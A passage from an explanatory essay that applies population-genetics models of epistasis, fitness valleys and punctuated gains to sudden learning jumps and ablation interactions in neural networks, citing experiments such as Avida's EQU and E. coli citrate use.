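error(t) = a₁e^(−λ₁t) + a₂e^(−λ₂t) + …

Each λ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that part of the error. The larger λ is, the faster that part shrinks. If the facts don't determine some part of the rule, its λ is zero, and in this network that part of the error never shrinks. Deeper networks can drift in the undetermined directions, but training on these facts doesn't steer them toward the right answer.

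Rydel tested all three outcomes in 200 artificial worlds, using networks with one, two and three layers. When the facts determined the rules, the networks learned all of them, but at different times. In the one-layer networks, the typical learning time ranged from 4,000 passes through the data for the fastest of 16 rules to about 21,000 for the slowest. At every depth, the theory predicted at least 98.8% of the learning times to within 25 passes. The predictions were based on the networks' starting weights and didn't need to be adjusted to their learning curves.

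In another experiment, the diagonal steps in the training data connected different places from the steps north and east, so the data did not show how diagonal steps related to the other two. Rydel then added one fact that joined the two ends of a known path. After another 2,000 passes, the two- and three-layer networks answered all the untrained questions correctly, and the one-layer networks answered 77% correctly. Copies that continued training without the new fact answered between 3% and 11% correctly.

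One fact could also join two separately learned maps. Before this fact was added, the networks correctly answered about one of the 80 questions that spanned both maps. After 30,000 more passes, they answered at least 77. The fact made all these inferences possible at once, but the networks still took time to learn them. One-layer networks typically needed about 24,000 passes to answer 72 correctly, and three-layer networks about 2,250. Along the way, 468 of the 600 networks lost at least one of the facts they had originally learned, and all but one of these networks recovered.

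An answer counted as correct if the right entity was the one nearest to the predicted point, so accuracy could jump while the entity's distance from that point shrank gradually. But this scoring rule can't explain the effect of the linking fact, because without that fact the distance hardly changed either.

These results come from linear networks in worlds where every rule is a sum of displacements, so they may not carry over to language models. But Okawa and colleagues' diffusion model had a similar problem. In one experiment, all the small shapes in its training images were triangles, which left open whether "small" referred only to size. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on small circles didn't solve the problem cleanly, because the model then forgot other combinations.

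## What is epistasis, and which of its models produce sudden gains?

In several models from population genetics, the study of how mutations spread over generations, a population shows no improvement for a long time and then improves quickly. Some of these models depend on epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which other mutations are present. In the other models, the mutations don't interact, and the delay occurs only because a needed mutation is rare.

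### Four ways for two mutations to combine

An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its fitness, written f, is the number of offspring it can expect to have. For two mutations, A and B, epistasis is

ε = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

This is B's effect when A is present, f(AB) − f(A), minus B's effect when A is absent, f(B) − f(neither). The table gives an invented example of each kind, with fitness measured relative to the original genotype.

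| Kind of epistasis | Neither | A only | B only | Both | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Sign | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.40 |

With magnitude epistasis, B adds 0.05 on its own and 0.15 after A, so its effect changes in size but not in direction. With sign epistasis, B is harmful on its own and helpful after A. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation is harmful without the other.

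Selection favours a mutation only if it helps when it appears. In the first two rows, either mutation can spread first. In the third row, A must spread before B. In the last row, neither can spread first, and the population can reach a fitness of 1.25 only through a less fit genotype.

Different kinds of epistasis can have the same ε. If A and B each raised fitness to 1.10 and together raised it to 1.60, ε would also be 0.40, but A and B could be acquired in either order.

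The value of ε also depends on the scale used to measure fitness. If A multiplies fitness by 1.10 and B multiplies it by 1.05, ε is 0.005, but it becomes zero if we use the logarithm of fitness. A change of scale like this can create or remove magnitude epistasis but not sign epistasis, because it doesn't change the ranking of genotypes by fitness.

Epistasis is common in nature. *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (Schaper, Johnston and Louis, 2011) describes an enzyme that differs at 168 positions between two species of bacteria. When researchers made these changes one at a time in one species, 63 were harmful, although all 168 together make no difference to fitness.

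### Which paths can selection follow?

Biologists often picture genotypes as places in a landscape, where height represents fitness and neighbouring places differ by one mutation. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, nearly the whole population shares one genotype at any time and moves only to fitter neighbours. A path is accessible if fitness rises at every step.

*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (Krug, 2019) reviews an experiment by Daniel Weinreich and colleagues on a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. Five mutations together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the drug cefotaxime. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. A later analysis also allowed mutations to reverse, and found 27 paths on which resistance rises at every step, out of more than 18 billion.

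A longer series of mutations will not necessarily be blocked somewhere. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, is usually associated with the view that a large landscape has so many paths that some will be open. Sewall Wright, another founder, stressed that a large landscape has many local peaks where a population can get stuck.

Franke, Klözer and colleagues compared these views using simulated landscapes in *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011). When they assigned fitness to genotypes at random, there was on average exactly one accessible path to the best genotype, however many mutations it required. Most such landscapes have no accessible path, and a few have many. But even a slight tendency for fitness to rise towards the best genotype made the number of accessible paths grow with the number of mutations. They found the same growth in measurements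 of a fungus with up to eight mutations.

A population can therefore often reach the best genotype even when most orders of mutation are blocked. Predicting which route it will take is harder, because many routes may remain open.

### Waiting to cross a valley

When no accessible path exists, a population has to cross a fitness valley by passing through less fit genotypes. If the intermediate genotypes are neutral (neither better nor worse than the original), biologists call it a plateau. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) works out how long the crossing takes in populations that reproduce without sex.

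In a small population, the first mutation can spread to everyone by chance before the second occurs. In a large population, the first mutation almost never spreads that far, but a small group of carriers may survive long enough for one of them to acquire the second mutation, which then spreads. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling.

Suppose the first mutation is neutral, the second occurs with probability μ per individual per generation, and the two together raise fitness by a small fraction s. The descendants of a new single mutant survive for T generations with a probability of about 1/T, and by then there are about T of them. A group that lasts this long therefore contains about T² individuals in total. Each has a chance μs of starting a successful line of double mutants, because the second mutation occurs with probability μ and a new double mutant escapes early extinction with a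 probability of about s. A group that lasts 1/√(μs) generations will probably succeed. The chance of lasting that long, and so of tunnelling, is about √(μs).

If the first mutation is equally rare, a population of N produces Nμ new single mutants in each generation. The rate of crossing is that number times the chance of success, and the expected wait is one divided by the rate. The examples in the table use a population of 100,000, a mutation rate of one in a million and an advantage s of 1%.

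| Mutations required | Expected wait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One helpful mutation | 1/(Nμs) | 1,000 generations |
| Two, the first neutral | 1/(Nμ√(μs)) | 100,000 generations |
| Two, the first lowering fitness by δ = 1% | δ/(Nμ²s) | 10 million generations |

The successful genotype spreads through most of the population in only about 1,000 generations, so on a graph of average fitness the rise looks like a jump after a wait of 100,000 generations or more. For a single helpful mutation, the wait and the rise take about equally long.

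Doubling the population halves all three waits. Doubling the mutation rate divides the second wait by about 2.8 and the third by four. These formulas assume that new single mutants appear less than once per generation, because otherwise several groups of mutants compete. The formulas also fail in small populations. In this example, if the first mutation is neutral and there are fewer than about 10,000 individuals, the first mutation usually spreads to everyone before the second occurs. The wait is then about 1/μ, or a million generations, regardless of population size.

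A longer series of mutations doesn't always take much longer. In this example, if the mutations before the last are all neutral and the population is large enough, requiring a third mutation makes each single mutant only about ten times less likely to succeed. If each of those earlier mutations reduces fitness by 1%, success becomes 10,000 times less likely.

The time until the first successful single mutant appears is exponentially distributed. About one population in ten would therefore cross within a tenth of the average time, and one in twenty would take more than three times the average. The chance of crossing in the next thousand generations stays the same however long the population has already waited, so a long wait isn't a sign that a jump is near.

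Fitter intermediate genotypes usually shorten the wait, but *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) reports that the wait lengthens again when the intermediates are almost as fit as the final genotype. The last mutation then gives hardly any advantage, so it often disappears by chance.

A population may also be able to gain fitness without crossing the valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* compares a mutation that helps immediately with a pair that helps more but whose first mutation is harmful. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate gain, even when it led to a dead end. Smaller and larger populations were more likely to cross the valley.

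### Blocks that are useless until complete

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, studied a model in which improvements must come in a fixed order. Each genotype is a string of bits divided into blocks, and a block is complete when all its bits are 1. Fitness is one plus the number of complete blocks, counted from the left up to the first incomplete one. The third block therefore has no effect on fitness until the first two are complete.

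The model has epistasis at two levels. Within a block, a correct bit is worth nothing until all the others are correct. Between blocks, the second is worth nothing without the first. With neither of the first two blocks complete, fitness is 1. It is 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 3 with both, so

ε = 3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 1

The researchers simulated populations of such strings, copying fitter strings more often and changing each bit with a small probability. Average fitness stayed level for long periods, called epochs, and rose quickly between them. In one version with eight blocks of eight bits and 200 strings, finding the best string required testing about 500,000 strings on average. The blocks were always completed in the same order, but some runs needed fewer than 100,000 tests and others many more than a million.

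Fitness can level off between gains even when the gains have no fixed order. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999), in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, give an example with three blocks of ten bits that can be completed in any order. Completing a block always adds 1 to fitness, whatever the state of the others, so there is no epistasis between blocks. The population still improved in steps, completing its first block around generation 20, its second around generation 60 and its third around generation 170. Fitness may therefore rise in steps because the parts of each improvement depend on one another, even if the improvements are independent.

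The incomplete blocks keep changing at random during these epochs because selection doesn't act on them, and eventually one of the strings happens to have a complete new block. So the population isn't stuck on a peak, even though its fitness stays constant until then.

In real organisms, random changes of this kind may not reach every genotype that has the same fitness. Schaper and colleagues studied this in short strands of RNA, which fold into shapes held together by pairs of matching bases. Reversing a pair, for example from G–C to C–G, requires two mutations, and the first one breaks the bond. The sequences that fold into the same shape therefore form separate groups, and single mutations can't turn a sequence in one group into a sequence in another without changing the shape along the way. For strands of 15 bases, each shape had about 29 groups on average. Some groups were within one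 mutation of many more new shapes than others, so a population's history affects which improvements it can reach.

### Sudden gains without a valley

*Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2020) shows that stasis and jumps can occur without a fitness valley or plateau. The term "punctuated equilibrium" comes from the study of fossils, where species often change little for millions of years before new ones appear abruptly.

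In their model, helpful mutations are available but rare. Suppose that everyone in the population has the same genotype until a fitter one appears. The share x of the fitter genotype then changes according to

dx/dt = (f_new − f_old) · x(1 − x)

If x is exactly zero, it stays at zero, however large the advantage would be. A population with only one genotype is therefore at a saddle point. Its composition doesn't change, but the population would move away from that point as soon as a fitter genotype appeared. This saddle point is in the space of possible populations, so it can exist even where the fitness landscape slopes steadily upwards.

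Suppose a population of 100,000 has ten helpful mutations available, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per individual per generation and each giving a 10% advantage. One of them occurs about every 1,000 generations, but nine times out of ten it soon disappears by chance, so the average wait for a successful one is about 10,000 generations. A successful mutation then needs little more than 200 generations to take over. In a larger population the wait is shorter, while the takeover time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

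These ten mutations can be independent of each other. Fitness still rises in steps, and the steps become less frequent because fewer improvements remain. On average, the wait for the last of the ten takes about a third of the total time. The last improvement is no harder to find than the others and doesn't depend on them, but someone who saw only the fitness curve might conclude otherwise.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this pattern is normal for large, well-adapted populations. They also argue that a landscape with very many dimensions has far more saddles than peaks, so an upward step is almost always available. However, the waits are clearly separate from the jumps only if a new helpful mutation rarely appears before the last one has taken over, which probably requires harmful mutations to outnumber helpful ones by a factor of about N. The pattern can break down if the mutation rate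 rises sharply or a change in the environment makes many mutations helpful at once.

### Global epistasis

In global epistasis, mutations interact only through their combined effect on the organism. Under the definition in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues, 2025), each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait E, whatever other mutations are present. Fitness is a curved function of E, so a mutation's effect on fitness depends on the current value of E.

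Suppose fitness is 1 − e^(−E). A mutation that adds 0.105 to E always removes 10% of the gap between the current fitness and the maximum of 1. It adds 0.05 to a fitness of 0.5, but only 0.01 to a fitness of 0.9. The mutation's effect depends only on the organism's current fitness, regardless of which mutations produced it.

This can make the overall gain predictable even if the individual mutations are not. If 100 such mutations are available, nobody can say which ten will spread first, but any ten will raise fitness from 0.5 to about 0.83. Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues reported a similar pattern in yeast in 2014. Helpful mutations had smaller effects in fitter strains, and fitness rose predictably even though different populations acquired different mutations.

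Each gain in this example is smaller than the last, so there is no jump. An S-shaped curve can produce a jump. If fitness is 1/(1 + e^(−E)), a mutation that adds 1 to E raises fitness by 0.004 when E is −6 and by 0.23 when E is −1. A steady supply of such mutations would raise fitness slowly at first and then steeply. The slow start would probably last longer in practice, because selection only weakly favours mutations with such small effects.

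The order of mutations doesn't matter in either example. A mutation that raises E helps regardless of which other mutations are present, so there is no sign epistasis and only one peak.

A hidden trait can also produce abrupt changes in function. Schulte and colleagues reanalysed measurements of a fluorescent protein with a blue and a red version, which differ by 13 mutations. They placed all 8,192 combinations on a single scale, with the blue version near 0.9 and the red version near −0.9. Most combinations were close to zero and barely glowed in either colour. A path of single mutations connects the two versions only if proteins as weak as 0.53 count as working. At that threshold, one mutation on the path has to switch the protein from blue (0.53 or more) to red (−0.53 or less).

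In the real protein, specific mutations also interact with each other in ways that no single curve can explain. But Schulte and colleagues found that similar bottlenecks were common in a simplified model in which the mutations' effects on the trait add up, provided that most mutations had very small effects and a few had large ones. An abrupt switch alone therefore doesn't show that specific mutations depend on each other.

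### Simpler functions as a foundation

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether a complex function evolves more readily from simpler ones. The experiments used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. A program received extra time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times faster, whereas the two easiest functions each doubled its speed.

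Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could replicate but couldn't perform any of the functions. The researchers varied which functions they rewarded:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

Rewards for simpler functions mattered, but no particular function was essential. The middle row covers every choice of one or two unrewarded functions, with ten populations for each choice, and EQU evolved in at least one population for each. When all the functions earned rewards, the immediate ancestors of the first EQU programs could perform four to eight of the eight simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one of these ancestors.

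The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when all functions earned rewards. Their programs tended to be shorter, which may also have made EQU harder to build. The experiment shows only that EQU is much less likely to evolve within a fixed time without the other rewards, not that it can't evolve.

EQU appeared suddenly after a long period of preparation. The first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and by a double mutation in the other four. The researchers traced one population in full. Its first EQU program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of these 35 instructions, 27 had evolved during the experiment, 26 of them before any program could perform EQU. Simpler functions also used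 22 of the 35.

The last two steps in this population were an example of sign epistasis. The first mutation destroyed a simpler function, NAND, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that led to EQU, so the population tunnelled through a fitness valley. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. Harmful mutations came immediately before EQU in five of the 23 populations, and three of these mutations were necessary for it.

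### Citrate use in E. coli

The best-known example in living organisms comes from an experiment that began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium E. coli. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how the bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which E. coli normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it, but by generation 31,500 one of them had bacteria that could.

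The long wait could mean that the change required one extremely rare mutation, or that a more ordinary mutation was useful only after earlier ones. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the same population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. They concluded that at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely had appeared by generation 20,000.

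Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then identified the change that produced the ability. E. coli already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication of a stretch of DNA put a copy of the gene under the control of a promoter (a sequence that switches genes on) that works when oxygen is present.

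At least three distinct lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved. The model of Bakhtin and colleagues is simpler, with one genotype at a time taking over the population. Blount and colleagues found that bacteria from all three lineages could evolve citrate use, but some lineages were more likely to do so than others. They concluded that several mutations had contributed to the potential to evolve it.

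At least one earlier mutation seems to have helped in a different way. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes a mutation in the gltA gene that helped the bacteria grow on acetate. The first citrate users were very poor at using citrate, and this mutation helped save them from extinction. So an earlier mutation can matter by letting a weak new ability survive, even if the ability could have appeared without it.

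Bacteria that used only glucose survived as a minority after the ability evolved because they were still better at using glucose, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*.

Other researchers later selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained bacteria that could use it much sooner, through similar genetic changes. The original wait was therefore probably long because of the conditions of the experiment as well as the need for earlier mutations.

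### Inferring the order of mutations

The researchers who used Avida could trace every ancestor of a program. Cancer researchers often have only one sample from each tumour, which shows its mutations but not the order in which they occurred. A conjunctive Bayesian network is a statistical model that estimates this order from many such samples.

The model is a graph in which an arrow from mutation A to mutation B means that B can occur only after A. A mutation with several incoming arrows can occur only after all the mutations they come from, which is why the network is called "conjunctive". Once these are present, the mutation occurs at its own constant rate. A program searches for the arrows and rates that make the observed samples most probable, usually allowing for some measurement error.

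Suppose that mutation C requires both A and B, which are independent of each other. Only five of the eight combinations can then occur: none, A alone, B alone, A with B, and all three. If many tumours had C without A, the graph would probably be wrong.

The absence of such tumours is weaker evidence, especially if A is common. For example, if A occurs in 80% of tumours and B occurs independently in 10%, only 2% of tumours should have B without A. A sample of 50 tumours would have a 36% chance of containing none, and researchers might wrongly conclude that B requires A. The method also normally assumes that all tumours follow the same graph, so mixing two types of cancer can produce false arrows or hide real ones.

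A graph of strict requirements can't represent some kinds of dependence. EQU, for example, needed simpler functions to build on, but no particular one of them. The standard model also assumes that mutations accumulate and never disappear. In Avida, 20 of the 23 mutations that produced EQU removed at least one function that the parent could perform. A researcher who recorded only the finished programs' functions could therefore miss some that had helped EQU evolve.

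In reciprocal sign epistasis, mutations A and B are each harmful alone but helpful together, so tumours with both will be much more common than tumours with only one. The samples are then evidence that the mutations depend on each other, but they don't show which came first, and the order may differ from one tumour to the next.

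## Do epistasis models carry over to neural networks?

Epistasis models can describe training only if their terms have counterparts in a network. The natural counterpart of fitness is the loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The other terms match less neatly:

| Population genetics | Neural network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | All the weights, or a list of the circuit parts that have formed | Parts can be half-formed |
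| Mutation | A change in the weights, or the formation of one part | Training changes almost every weight at every step |
| Population | One training run | A run has no rare variants |
| Several separate populations | Runs with different random seeds | Little difference |

A single training run is comparable to a whole population when nearly all the population's members share one genotype, because each is then a single point moving through a landscape. Runs with different seeds resemble the 12 separate populations of E. coli, which neither compete nor exchange genes.

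### Two parts that need each other

In the product model with two parts, the loss is ½(1 − x₁x₂)². Fitness is therefore −½ with neither part, −½ with either part alone and 0 with both. The epistasis formula gives

ε = 0 − (−½) − (−½) + (−½) = ½

In the product model, the interaction is positive, and the intermediate steps are neutral because one part alone neither helps nor harms. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) explains that a landscape can have several peaks only if it has reciprocal sign epistasis, which the product model lacks. The model's closest genetic counterpart is therefore a neutral plateau, and models of valley crossing fit it poorly.

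With three parts, testing pairs can miss the interaction. If the third part is absent, adding either or both of the other two changes nothing, so their epistasis is zero. If the third part is present, their epistasis is ½. A researcher who tested every pair in a network that had none of the parts would wrongly conclude that they don't interact.

### When the plateau becomes a valley

Many training methods use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This can turn a saddle point into a local minimum, where training can get stuck. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves that, with weight decay, setting all weights to zero gives a local minimum of the loss in any linear network with two or more hidden layers (at least three sets of weights). With one hidden layer, zero is either a saddle point or the global minimum.

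The product model shows why the number of parts matters. With three equal parts and weight decay of strength γ, each part changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − x³)x² − γx

While x is small, it grows only if x² is larger than γx, so x must be larger than γ. If γ is 0.02, parts that start at 0.03 grow, but parts that start at 0.01 shrink toward zero. With two parts, growth and decay are both proportional to x, so the parts grow from any positive starting strength as long as γ is below 1.

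Ziyin and colleagues also show that common ways of choosing starting weights can leave a deep network in this trap on some tasks. Their proofs cover linear networks with a single output, but they saw a similar collapse in a standard image classifier when they increased weight decay.

Random noise in training could in principle carry a network out of such a trap, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that escape can take an extremely long time if the barrier is large compared with the noise. In the standard approximation, the wait grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier to noise, so raising the ratio from 10 to 20 makes the wait about 22,000 times longer. A training run has a single network, which has to cross the barrier itself. A large population can cross more easily because only a few of its members need to carry the harmful mutation, and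 making that mutation twice as harmful only doubles the wait.

The noise may not push a network towards new abilities either. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) studied linear networks with weight decay, trained on one randomly chosen example at a time. The networks could jump from one local minimum to another of lower rank, which combines fewer independent patterns, but could not jump back, so crossing a valley in this way removes parts from a network instead of adding them.

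### Following a slope and waiting for a mutation

Even on a neutral plateau, populations and networks stay there for different reasons. A population stays until a rare event occurs, and that event doesn't become more likely as time passes.

A network makes progress throughout the plateau. In the product model, growth in one part increases the gradient for the other. If two parts start at 0.01, each has reached 0.1 halfway through the plateau, although the loss has fallen by only 2%. Someone who could measure the parts could work out how much longer the plateau will last. This is the most important difference for forecasting, because the genetic models with rare mutations give only the probability of a gain, while a model of gradient descent could predict when it will happen.

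The contrast between blind mutation and a guided slope isn't absolute, however. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and most training methods fit the same equation:

change = M f + b + noise

Here f is the slope of performance, M determines how far the system moves in each direction for a given slope, and b covers other influences such as momentum. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size. In a population, M is the variation among its members. Mutations arise whether or not they improve performance, but selection among existing variants follows the slope. Selection can't move the population in a direction where its members don't vary, such as towards a double mutant that hasn't appeared yet. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis,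 so it doesn't predict when a gain will come.

Weights also change continuously and simultaneously, which can make a valley shallower. In the earlier example of reciprocal sign epistasis, a population that adds one mutation at a time has to fall from a fitness of 1.00 to 0.95 before reaching 1.25. If it could instead make each change gradually, and fitness varied smoothly in between, the best route would fall only to 0.9875. Gradient descent would still not enter this shallower valley without noise.

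Finally, ordinary training has no recombination, in which two parents' genes combine in their offspring, and no selection among individuals. Both have counterparts when developers merge models by averaging their weights and keep the best results. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to such families of models and treats dependence between skills as epistasis. In simulations where skills depended on each other, merging two well-adapted parents could produce a worse offspring because it broke up combinations that worked. Gilestro calls this an untested hypothesis for large language models and adds that nobody can yet measure how entangled two real skills are.

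### When random mutation resembles gradient descent

Under certain conditions, mutation and selection do behave like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that repeatedly adds a small random number to every weight in a network. It always keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β means stricter selection. They proved that when the mutations are very small, the weights move on average according to

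dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇L(x)

where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. A single run also has random noise, so only the average over many runs matches plain gradient descent. In one test, a network with 90 weights learned a sine curve, and the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent although the individual runs fluctuated around it. A network with eight hidden layers gave a similar result.

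The proof covers one network that changes through tiny mutations, without a population. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the match no longer holds if the mutations are too large. The genetic models of long waits don't meet these conditions, because their mutations are rare and each makes a definite change, such as switching on a gene. The proof therefore doesn't justify applying the waiting times from those models to neural networks.

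The match also depends on the rule for accepting mutations. If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, it follows the direction of the gradient, but its speed hardly depends on the slope's steepness. Plain gradient descent slows down on a plateau because the slope is small. This procedure would not slow down as long as the mutations remained small enough, so the two can have plateaus of different lengths even when they follow the same slope.

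Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, obtained a related result for a search method based on a model from population genetics. The method tries several random changes at each step and keeps the best. Its average step approaches that of gradient descent as the number of tries goes to infinity. This result requires small steps and a nonzero gradient, so it doesn't apply at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero.

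They also give a formula for how rarely a random change points in nearly the same direction as the gradient. With 100 weights, it comes within 30 degrees less than once in 10³⁰ tries. But a search can make progress without finding the steepest direction, because around half of all random directions improve an untrained network, even if only slightly. With 20 tries per step, a network with about 10,000 weights passed 60% accuracy on handwritten digits after 800 steps.

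### Measuring epistasis by removing parts

Researchers can measure epistasis directly in a finished network by removing two parts separately and then together. If d is the increase in loss after a removal, the interaction is

E = d(both) − d(A) − d(B)

This is the genetic formula with its sign reversed, because a higher loss is worse and a higher fitness is better. The table shows three simple cases in which the damage from losing a whole function is 1:

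| Relation between the parts | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each has its own function | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If two parts each need the other, removing either one does all the damage, so removing both does less damage than the sum of the two separate removals. If either part can do the other's job, the damage appears only when both are removed.

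Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, made this measurement in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. They removed rows of weights from its neuron blocks. Each row controls one of the numbers that a block adds to the vector at each position. Removing one row from the ninth layer raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, so the interaction was

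E = 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118

Almost all of the damage came from the interaction. Its positive sign is evidence against the rows needing each other. The model works almost normally when only one row is removed, so each seems able to make up for the loss of the other.

The rows may be redundant, although Tzanakakis and colleagues don't call them that. Alternatively, a network might tolerate one small disturbance but fail when two add up, even if the rows do different jobs. This would resemble global epistasis. The researchers also warn that removing rows completely can push a network into unusual kinds of failure.

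They also halved the rows instead of removing them, and the interaction was still positive, at 0.0528. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the sign of the interaction can depend on how strong the intervention is. In the product model, where each part needs the other, halving one of two finished parts raises the loss by 0.125 and halving both raises it by 0.281, which gives a positive interaction of 0.031. Removing the parts completely gives an interaction of −0.5.

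A case with known backups supports the general rule. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy the right name in sentences such as the one about John and Mary, and backup heads take over if researchers remove the first group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing both groups together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing them separately added up to 0.67. For the same number of randomly chosen heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

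### One sign, several meanings

A negative interaction can also have more than one cause. Tzanakakis and colleagues studied three rows in a single layer of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Removing row 227 raised the loss by 699%, row 161 by 287% and row 749 by only 2%. They then removed the rows in pairs:

| Rows removed | Increase in loss | Sum of the separate increases |
|---|---|---|
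| 227 and 161 | 867% | 986% |
| 227 and 749 | 773% | 701% |
| 161 and 749 | 2% | 289% |

The last pair has a large negative interaction, but the two rows don't depend on each other in the ordinary sense. Removing row 749 very slightly harms the intact model, yet it repairs nearly all the damage caused by removing row 161. Geneticists would call this sign epistasis, because the same change is harmful in one setting and helpful in another. The researchers repeated the measurement with separate code and got the same values, but they don't know the mechanism.

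Different studies also use different words and signs for the same pattern, so a reader has to check each formula before comparing results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses a formula that is positive when a part matters more after another is removed, which agrees with E. *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks* (2011) measures epistasis by fitness, so a positive value means that two mutations together do less harm than expected. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects "redundancy", although this also happens when each part needs the other.

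Removing parts one at a time can miss important ones. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports several attention heads in GPT-2 that seem unimportant when removed alone but matter in combination with others. Including interactions in a model can also improve its predictions. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured the effects of removing various combinations of ten rows in DNABERT-2, then predicted the effects of other combinations. A model with a separate effect for each row had an R² of 0.58, and adding an interaction for every pair raised it to 0.79.

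These predictions concern a finished network, whose interactions may not show what was needed during training. The induction heads in Singh and colleagues' network backed each other up by the end, but the circuit could not have formed without both matching and copying. The two DNABERT-2 rows might have developed independently, or one might have appeared long after the other. Telling which happened would require earlier checkpoints.

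Removing parts from an early checkpoint measures what they contribute now, not what they will contribute later. If two parts in the product model each have a strength of 0.01, removing one or both raises the loss by only about 0.0001. Strengthening them reveals more, because raising either one to full strength barely lowers the loss, but raising both lowers it to zero.

### Reading a network through its history

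Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the studies of BERT's grammar and of hidden breakthroughs, argues that researchers should pay more attention to how a network developed. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she criticises explanations based only on the finished model. Like stories about how an animal got its spots, these explanations can assign a current purpose to a structure that only looks useful.

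Saphra borrows several ideas from evolutionary biology. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning that it once had a function and lost it. It may depend on something that formed earlier, as a complex eye depends on sensitivity to light. It may compete with another structure, or be a side effect with no function.

Most of these ideas have support from research on neural networks. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, but the classifiers don't seem to need them. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes an experiment that prevented such neurons from forming during training, and performance improved. The induction heads that Xu saw lose their role also look vestigial, and the two strategies in BERT seemed to compete. Evidence that one structure depends on an earlier one is harder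 to get.

A model's training history can also help answer questions that can't be answered from the finished model alone. When Saphra and colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds, the results fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. One cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

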